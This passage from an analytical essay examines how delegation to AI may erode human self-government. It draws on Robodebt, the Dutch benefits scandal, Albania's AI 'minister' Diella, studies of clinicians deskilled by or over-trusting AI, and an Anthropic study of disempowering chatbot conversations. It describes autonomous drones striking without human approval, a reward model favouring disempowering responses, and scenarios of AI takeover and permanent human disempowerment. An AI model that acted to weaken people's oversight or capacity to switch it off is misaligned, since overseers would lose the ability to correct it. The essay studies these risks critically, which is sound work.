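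Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost her job, lived on benefits for the second half, and correctly reported that she was earning nothing. The program would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and the agency would demand that she repay much of her benefit. Staff had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

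Australian law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own, so no formal power moved to the machine. But if neither the claimant nor an official stepped in, the program's figure became a debt, and the agency could send debt collectors or seize the claimant's tax refund.

Appeals exposed the error early but did not stop it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

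Deanna Amato sued after the agency took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government gave up its defence, and the Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averaging. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

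### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved more human judgment. For over a decade, the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small mistakes such as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used a program that learned from past cases to choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and gave staff no reasons for a high score, so they could not tell a parent why the authority suspected her.

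Human judges made the harm worse. For years the country's highest administrative court accepted the practice of demanding the full amount, and rejected it only in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect the parents. The cabinet resigned a month later. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

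These scandals are weak evidence that superhuman AI would treat claimants badly, because the Australian program was plainly worse than a careful official and much of the Dutch harm came from a rule that people had made and enforced. The scandals are better evidence of how delegation spreads, since Australia let its program run autonomously to save money and did not wait for a machine that made better decisions.

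It is more worrying that claimants, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament needed years to stop either practice, even though anyone can understand why dividing by 26 gives the wrong answer. A program that weighed thousands of facts about each claimant would probably make fewer mistakes, but outsiders would find them much harder to prove.

### Automation in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to test "high-impact" AI systems, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other serious effects. Agencies' chief AI officers could grant exceptions.

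In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. It makes sense to involve people mainly in refusals, because a wrongful refusal can deny a patient treatment, while a wrongful payment only costs money. But the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a financial reason to recommend refusal.

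Contractors can also become hard to replace. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, notes that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, said the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch also cites a warning by Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that trade-secret laws often protect such companies from public review. An agency that relies on their software may be legally responsible for a decision but unable to show a claimant how the software reached it.

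### A minister and a party leader in name only

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot. Rama promised that it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The decrees that created the new cabinet covered 16 ministries and a virtual one, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*.

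The decrees gave the authority to Rama, making him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

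Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court ruled that the provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or general rules that it could review. The court described Diella as a software platform that processes procurement data and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

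The opposition lost the case, but the court agreed with much of its argument that an AI can't be a minister. The court wrote that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law give to officials. It added that the official who holds a power remains responsible for what an AI system does in exercising it, and that the state must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Since the court never ruled on the merits of the complaint, it is unclear how strongly these statements will bind later governments.

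Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, so presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. They had a point, because calling Diella a minister encourages citizens to blame a program for choices that Rama and his officials make.

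Diella's work was still unclear nearly a year after its appointment. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Rama expected it to help evaluate tenders eventually, but that the government had not fully explained how. By then, prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on Diella's first anniversary. The investigation was still under way, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

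The case shows a weakness in Rama's promise. Even if nobody can bribe a machine, a dishonest bidder can still bribe the people who write the tender conditions, choose the machine's data and maintain its software. The case does not show that AI fails to reduce corruption, because Diella has apparently had no opportunity to reduce it.

In September 2025, a small Japanese party called Path to Rebirth made a similar gesture by announcing that an AI would lead it. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down after the party won no seats in elections. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who had won the contest to succeed him, was to assist the AI as nominal leader. The party planned to let the AI decide matters such as how to divide resources among members, but not dictate their political activities. This may have given the AI some authority within the party, but it transferred no public power because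 the party held no seats.

### Why legal decisions need reasons

A legal decision must follow rules that bind whoever makes it, and the losing side needs a way to check that it does. A good outcome is not enough, whereas a chess move is good if it helps the player win, even if nobody can explain why. Suppose an agency refuses Dana's claim for unemployment benefits because it believes she resigned. She can dispute that reason by producing her dismissal letter, but if the agency told her only that her eligibility score was 0.38, she would not know what to dispute.

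Reasons also help people who are not involved in the case. A tribunal can compare them with the statute, and other claimants can learn what the agency expects. If the tribunal accepts that caring for a parent was a good reason for Dana to turn down night shifts, the next carer can rely on that decision. Jukni notes in *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, support the right of people harmed by an algorithm to understand and challenge the outcome. But people need some skill to use such a right, and by Jukni's figures, only 23.8% of people in Albania had at least basic digital skills, although about 95% of the country's public services were online.

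Human officials don't always give honest reasons either, since some decide on instinct and look for a justification afterwards. A language model could write Dana a clearer letter than an overworked clerk could, but the letter is useful only if it describes what actually decided the case. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

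An agency could require a machine to base each decision only on grounds it states, and reopen the case if one of them turns out to be false. This might make decisions less accurate, because the machine could no longer use patterns too subtle for it to explain. That would be a strong objection in medicine, but in law some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting so that people can contest the result. How much loss to accept depends on whether governing better also makes a government legitimate.

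### Laws too complex to follow

Giving people reasons for an official decision helps only if they can understand the law behind it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may draft and interpret laws in ways that suit machines, and that citizens could eventually be unable to deal with the legal system without AI help.

Under such laws, a benefit formula could adjust Dana's payment every week according to hundreds of facts about her rent, health and local job market, and might treat her more fairly than a flat rate. An AI assistant could tell her correctly whether a Saturday job would reduce her payment. But neither she nor her member of parliament could examine the whole formula and argue that it was unjust. If she appealed, she would need one machine to dispute another's decision, and the tribunal might need a third to decide which was right.

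Few people understand their country's tax law today, but accountants and judges do. If an AI that was superhuman at law wrote judgments drawing on ten thousand earlier cases, even the best lawyers might be unable to tell whether it had followed those cases. Human judges would then have little basis for reversing its judgments on appeal.

Veitch argues, more radically, that autonomous AI is creating a form of power that is neither legal nor illegal, which he calls *algorithmic a-legality*. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't judge its intentions, and the threat of punishment doesn't influence it. He therefore considers it a category mistake to apply legal rules to its reasoning. He thinks even authoritarian states will be unable to hold this power to account.

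The claim seems too strong. Courts order owners to pay for dog bites, even though a dog isn't a legal person either. The Albanian court took the same approach by holding officials responsible for the systems they use, and an Australian court could judge Robodebt unlawful without asking what the program intended. Veitch's concern is more plausible where nobody clearly runs a system. He discusses AI agents that hold their own funds and operate on blockchains, which are databases that many computers maintain together. Officials could also be legally responsible for a system they run but unable to find its mistakes, and a-legality doesn't describe that problem.

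### What European law requires

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that European or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the last exception, Dana's parliament could authorise a fully automated benefits office.

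The word "solely" could also weaken the right, since an agency might hire someone to click "approve" on every decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems. It classifies some as *high-risk*, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits and those that help judges research and apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice their own tendency to trust the systems too much, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the systems. Overseers may not be able to do all this in practice.

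From 2 August 2026, Article 14 was due to require human oversight of AI systems that judge people's claims. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment which took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, including this one. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The transparency duties in Article 50, which give people the right to know when they are dealing with a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026, as Jukni notes.

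### AI arbitrators and judges' assistants

AI is easier to introduce in private arbitration than in court, because the two sides choose who settles their dispute and can agree to use AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are argued only in writing. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Two builders arguing over an unpaid invoice may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap decision to a better one that takes much longer.

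Their agreement doesn't justify the same arrangement in a public court. Dana can't choose another benefits agency, and a ruling in her case may bind people who never agreed to the arrangement. Arbitration can also weaken public law indirectly. If most construction disputes went to AI arbitrators, human judges would have fewer chances to develop the rules.

Judges already use AI for research and drafting. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that judges may use it for support but may not let it replace their own reasoning. Two US federal judges withdrew faulty orders in July 2025 and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI tools to prepare them. Lawyers spotted the errors because the orders contained plainly false statements. If a well-argued draft steered a judge towards one reading of a statute, the influence would be much harder to notice, and the judge would still sign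 the order as her own.

### What states need from their citizens

Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, like economies, have depended on people. Governments needed people to pay taxes, work and fight, and educated them and gave them political rights partly for this reason. The researchers cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education helped turn them into democracies within two generations.

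*Rentier states*, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the population much, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how it is spent. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes and machines did most of the government's work, an ordinary democracy could come to resemble a rentier state. Citizens might still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

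The comparison is suggestive, but there are exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Its example suggests that a democracy could survive even if the state's income didn't depend on its citizens, but Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, keep order and defend the country. The Emirates has no personal income tax, yet it introduced compulsory military service for male citizens in 2014, so even an oil-rich state may need its citizens as soldiers. No state has yet been able to do without its citizens' taxes, labour and military service all at once.

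### Officials who refuse orders

Officials and soldiers also limit a government's power because they can refuse its orders. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without permission from his superiors. A machine that followed their orders exactly would have kept the gate shut. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government with an automated police force and army would not have to worry about its forces refusing orders, and might be able to detect and stop protests before they grew.

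This change has begun in war, if not in policing. Fukuyama writes that Ukrainian and Russian drones can identify and destroy targets without explicit permission, sometimes because their operators have lost contact with them. He thinks this erodes a principle the US military has committed itself to, that a person should approve any use of lethal force.

Refusal by officials is not a very reliable protection. The lawyers who warned about Robodebt in 2014 did not stop it, and Dutch officials went on demanding money from parents for years. Officials can also refuse to do what the law rightly requires. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, would not issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had upheld their right to marry. Still, a government that plans a serious crime needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may resign, leak documents or testify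 later. The royal commission on Robodebt could work out who had known what because officials had put their warnings in writing.

### The case for machine officials

Human officials also do harm through delay and inconsistency, which a defence of human government has to take into account. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their disability benefit appeals. A faster system could have given some of them an answer before they died. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

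Chance also plays a large part in human decisions. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that Colombians who sought asylum at one Miami court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain such a gap. A machine could treat all the applicants alike, and researchers could test this by changing one detail of a case and running it again, which they can't do with a judge. But a machine can also be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was when it divided people's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings.

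Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments may want AI officials because such officials would not take bribes, build up their own power or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But if governments prevent corruption by making these officials obedient, they also remove the chance that an official will refuse an unlawful order.

Engineers could instead try to build an AI official that refused to take bribes or break the law. Someone would have to decide what it should treat as unlawful, because officials and courts often disagree, as they did about Robodebt. If the government decided, it could remove the protection whenever it wanted to break the law. An independent court could decide, but only if its judges understood the system well enough to notice when the government had changed it.

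## Dependence: how formal control can outlast real control

The argument's fourth premise is that, as deference spreads, people lose the ability to decide otherwise, though they may keep the right.

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people with home-made bombs, gave a well-known early statement of the premise in his 1995 manifesto. He argued that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that in practice they had to accept their decisions, even though they would never hand over power on purpose. Eventually, running society would require decisions too complex for any person, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He condemned the murders but saw some merit in the reasoning.

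At least four processes could produce what Kaczynski describes as a single drift into dependence, and they need different remedies. People may lose their skills, approve decisions out of habit, rebuild their institutions to run at the machine's speed, or find that switching it off would do too much harm.

### Skills decay without practice

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark likely growths on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had adopted such a system. The centres' 19 doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the centres adopted the AI,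 and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The margin of error is also wide, with the fall estimated at between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

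*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors found at least one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after giving it up. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After giving it up, they did about as well as they had before using it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

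Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

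Even if the result were firm, it would cover only one visual skill over a few months. Hospitals can notice a decline in that skill because they count the adenomas doctors find, but a finance ministry has no similar way to measure the good ideas its staff miss. The 19 Polish doctors had also learned their skill before the AI arrived, so the study can't detect the more complete loss that could follow if nobody new learned it.

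Many lost skills don't matter much. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values. Seattle's council members don't need to do long division by hand, but they need to recognise a bad budget and have someone who can write a better one.

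Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to lose skills as basic as critical thinking and decision-making, even if the AI acts in their best interests. He compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. The comparison is apt in that a person who never makes decisions gets little chance to become good at them. But a conservatorship takes away legal rights, so a court has to consider whether the person is incapable. If people keep their rights but stop using them, there may be no such review.

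Practice is the obvious remedy. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that people who oversee AI work without it regularly, as pilots fly without autopilot, and be required to show that they can override it. But practising on real cases can do harm. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so doctors who practise without it may miss growths they would have found with it. Practising on recorded cases avoids this problem, and an AI system could also help teach the skill.

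### Approval becomes a habit

An overseer who has kept her skills can still stop using them. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

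People can also take a machine's failure to flag a problem as a sign that there is none. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader caught 71% working alone but only 39% with the AI.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial, of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given deliberately faulty advice still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

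These experiments show that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work. The fake AI in the mammogram experiment was wrong far more often than a real one would be, and no patient's health was at stake. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A minister may similarly sign whatever a trusted official puts in front of her. To learn how much a whole government approves out of habit, researchers would have to follow officials for years and know which decisions were wrong.

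Many governments rely on human overseers to make algorithms safe. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

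Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. For example, London police checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, and lets the agency and its supplier blame a junior official when something goes wrong.

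The documents he counted are not a representative sample of the world's laws, since 10 of the 14 about discretion concern two kinds of controversial American risk score. He also reports some contrary evidence, that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The algorithms he wrote about were often inaccurate or biased, whereas a superhuman machine would leave overseers fewer mistakes to catch. His survey shows that governments have relied on a weak safeguard, but it can't show how much control their citizens have lost.

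Green proposes moving oversight from the individual official to the institution. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and could use it only after public review and approval. One of Sánchez's cases supports this proposal. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time is unlikely to discover these error rates.

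Institutions can also interrupt the habit directly. Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the machine's, or managers could plant known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Planted errors work only if someone can still make a convincing mistake and recognise it as one, and such a person may be hard to find in a field where the machine is superhuman.

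### Deference in private conversations

People also defer to AI in private, where no law requires them to oversee it. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

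About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

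In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

The study mainly measures the *potential* for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values or does next. Clear signs of actual harm were less common, but they may be undercounted because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Because the researchers looked at single conversations, they could not see whether a person relied on Claude more each month.

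The study provides even less evidence about self-government. People who had Claude write all their love letters could still vote out their government. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link, which they did not test. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work alone, even if the AI's values shape the results more than their own do. Important work could then drift away from human values before any AI did it alone.

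An assistant could counteract the habit by helping people work out what they value before it recommends anything. Companies that train their systems on users' ratings may have little reason to build such an assistant, since users seem to like assistants that don't do this.

### Institutions adapt to the machine's speed

People could keep all their skills and check every decision carefully, yet still be unable to take over because the institution no longer works at a human pace. Suppose the agency that pays Dana's unemployment benefit has 100,000 claimants and reviews each of them once a year. If a caseworker can do 1,000 reviews a year, the agency needs 100 caseworkers. It then brings in an AI system, and parliament sees how fast the system is and passes a law requiring every payment to be adjusted weekly. That makes 5.2 million decisions a year. Even if the original 100 caseworkers had kept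 all their skills, returning to human decisions under the new law would require 5,200 caseworkers.

Every part of this change might be an improvement, and Dana may be glad that her payment rises the same week as her rent. But landlords, banks and other agencies will start to rely on weekly figures too, and each new use will make the old pace harder to restore. There is little evidence on this process. The closest case so far is the software company whose programmers submitted more code than their colleagues could review, and its managers may still be able to slow the work down if they choose.

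Reversing the process means changing the rules as well as the staff. Parliament could bring back annual reviews, or write a simple fallback into the law, such as paying everyone last month's amount until people have sorted out the problem. Stock exchanges already have a similar rule. If American share prices fall by 7% in a day, the exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes to give people time to think. Traders can tolerate the pause because it applies to everyone at once, whereas a firm that paused alone could lose business to faster rivals.

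### Switching off becomes too costly

A council should switch off its budget system if the harm from keeping it is greater than the cost of doing without it. That cost rises as the city comes to depend on the system, so the council has reason to tolerate more harm. In the first year of autonomous operation, the imagined Seattle might return to human budgeting for $5 million, because the old staff are still there. In that case, it would switch the system off over a fault that cost $6 million. Ten years later, the city would have to hire and train new budget staff, rebuild its records and live with some bad budgets in the meantime. If all this cost $200 million, a sensible council would tolerate a fault that cost $150 million.

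The supplier could also raise its fee by nearly $200 million before going back to human staff would save the city money. Competition between suppliers could prevent that, since the city might be able to switch to another AI cheaply. The city would then get a better price, but its residents would have no more control over the budget than before.

Elections make it easy to postpone switching the system off. The council that does it bears most of the burden, while later councils get most of the benefit. So each council may leave the job to the next, even though waiting makes it harder.

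A city can make its AI system easier to shut down by storing records in a form that people can use and by rehearsing a shutdown in one department at a time. It can also take back part of the system's work. Seattle, for example, could let the system keep forecasting revenue while people decided how to spend it. Kaczynski's remark that turning off the machines would amount to suicide applies to turning them all off at once, which hardly anyone would need to do.

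### When dependence is permanent

People can depend on something they could not safely do without and still govern themselves. They have long depended in this way on electricity, since a long power cut would kill people in any large city, and on surgeons, whom patients could not replace if they went on strike.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a stricter test for permanent human disempowerment, which it considers alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation as outcomes AI could bring about. People who survive must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. People can have meaningful influence without understanding every component of a system or watching everything it does, but they need institutions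 through which they can shape its aims, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements that govern it.

By this test, electricity is ordinary dependence. A city can't do without power, but its people can change who runs the grid, what electricity costs and how it's generated. Patients depend on surgeons, but other surgeons can judge a surgeon's work, and medical schools can train replacements. So the harm from switching something off is a poor measure of lost control if people can still change how it works. Superhuman AI is a harder case, because people may be unable to judge its work or train a human replacement. They could still judge some of its results, and could change its aims if they understood what the change would do.

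Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish people's present influence from their prospects. H measures effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and Q is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given a dangerous process such as mass delegation. An occupied country may have a low H but a high Q, because its people are likely to regain their independence. A rich democracy might have a high H but a falling Q if it still ran its own affairs but was dismantling what it would need to regain control after losing it. Both numbers are hard to estimate, and H has no agreed unit.

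Their distinction exposes a large gap in the evidence. The studies of doctors, officials and Claude's users show that people rely on machines, sometimes too much, but none of them gives a reason why people could not recover. People can relearn lost skills with teaching, and an aligned AI would presumably teach anyone who asked. If the machines are aligned, something other than lost skills has to make the loss of influence permanent. Competition could, if any country that slowed down fell behind its rivals, and so could a ruler who used the machines to stop others from taking back control. The second condition would not be met if people could recover their influence but never wanted to.

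The test is probably too strict a guide to what people should worry about. A society that lost control of its affairs for 300 years and then regained it would not count as permanently disempowered, though about twelve generations would never have governed themselves. A temporary loss of control would fall short of an existential catastrophe, but it could still be very bad.

### Would a wise AI warn people?

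The most serious objection to the fourth premise starts from the argument's own assumption that AI systems pursue what people intend. If they do, and people don't intend to lose control, the systems should warn them of the drift and help them stop it. Even a selfish minister who wants to keep her power, or a selfish shareholder who wants to keep her money, has reason to ask whether a new arrangement will turn her into a figurehead. If an honest and wise adviser says that it will, she can choose a different arrangement. On this view, people would have to be remarkably careless to hand over everything without ever asking where it would lead.

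One answer is that a warning does not remove competition. Suppose one firm tells its AI to make the firm as powerful as possible, and a rival gives the same order but adds that its directors must stay in charge. If this condition makes the rival any less effective, the first firm will grow faster. Even if the rival's AI explains the danger perfectly, the directors will still have to choose between giving up control and losing customers.

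But the second firm may survive with a smaller share of the market. In the market-share model, autonomous firms with a 2% advantage per quarter need 58 years to grow from 1% of the market to half. In that time, aligned AI systems could help governments negotiate a rule that binds every firm, as a trading halt binds every trader. And although the first firm's owners would have given up running the company, they might still receive the profits and spend them as they liked, which may be the power that mattered to them.

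Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a more general complaint in his 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He describes conversations in which people keep moving the hard part of the problem, like the pea in a shell game. Someone who accepts that the economy may stop depending on people says that the state will protect people. If the state may stop depending on people too, they say that culture will restrain the state. Leaving the problem to future AI can be another move of this kind. The "flinches" happen when people see the problem and turn to a more familiar one.

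The complaint is fair where each safeguard depends on another that has the same weakness. But it doesn't refute the objection, because people who avoid a problem can still be right that it has a solution. An aligned adviser also differs from the economy or the state because, by assumption, it serves people whether or not they are useful to it.

An AI adviser has to serve somebody in particular. An AI aligned with a ministry might tell the minister how to keep her power but refuse to help citizens weaken the ministry. The best warnings would then go to people who already have power, who might use them to keep everyone else out. The Queen's Dilemma also suggests that an adviser told only to get the best results may have no reason to protect anyone's part in the decision.

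The objection also assumes that the AI is wise, as well as aligned and skilled in one field. An AI could be superhuman at budgets but poor at predicting how a city's institutions will change over 30 years, since there are few past cases to learn from. Companies also may not train it to give unwelcome advice. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores AI responses for use in training. Its makers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. A defender of the objection can fairly say that such a system isn't aligned yet.

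Good advice can also fail because the people who receive it have reasons to ignore it, as the lawyers' early warnings about Robodebt did. Officials might take an AI's warning more seriously if the AI had been right many times before, but those who wanted the savings would still have a reason to ignore it.

Anyone who relies on wise advice as a safeguard, then, has to assume that people with real control will ask for it early enough, that it will be sound about slow social change as well as budgets, and that following it will require little sacrifice or rivals can agree to share the sacrifice. Pessimists have to assume either that competition is too strong for such agreements, even with excellent AI negotiators, or that AI systems good enough to run a government will be unable to foresee or explain how their use is affecting it. The second assumption will be hard to maintain if AI keeps improving,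 so the pessimists' case depends mostly on competition and on whom the advisers serve.

The outcome could also depend on what people want. A population might understand the warning and carry on anyway, as many smokers do. The AI would have done everything the objection relies on, and the handover would continue with people's informed consent.

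## Self-government when a machine would govern better

People who understood the warning and handed their government to AI anyway might live very well, with short hospital queues, fair courts and balanced budgets. The argument's fifth premise is that they would still lose something that matters. Whether the premise is true depends on what self-government is good for.

Losing power is different from suffering harm. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) divides disempowerment into three parts that can occur separately. People suffer *incapacitation* if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, *disenfranchisement* if humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation, and *domination* if someone has illegitimate power over them. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power and whose goals do not include human flourishing, but the distinctions also apply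 to an obedient system that people put in charge.

The residents of a well-run Seattle might suffer no incapacitation, even though they had lost their say over the city. Whether the machine dominated them would depend on whether its power was legitimate. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has power over the players but uses it with their consent and to help them, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. Bales leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad, and points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a country differs from a democracy losing it. So the fifth premise needs a reason to think that disenfranchisement or domination is bad even for people who can live as they like.

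### Plato's navigator

In the *Republic*, from around 375 BC, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose owner is strong but short-sighted, slightly deaf and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato argues that ruling is a skill, and that winning a vote doesn't give anyone that skill. He concludes that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers rule them or their rulers become philosophers.

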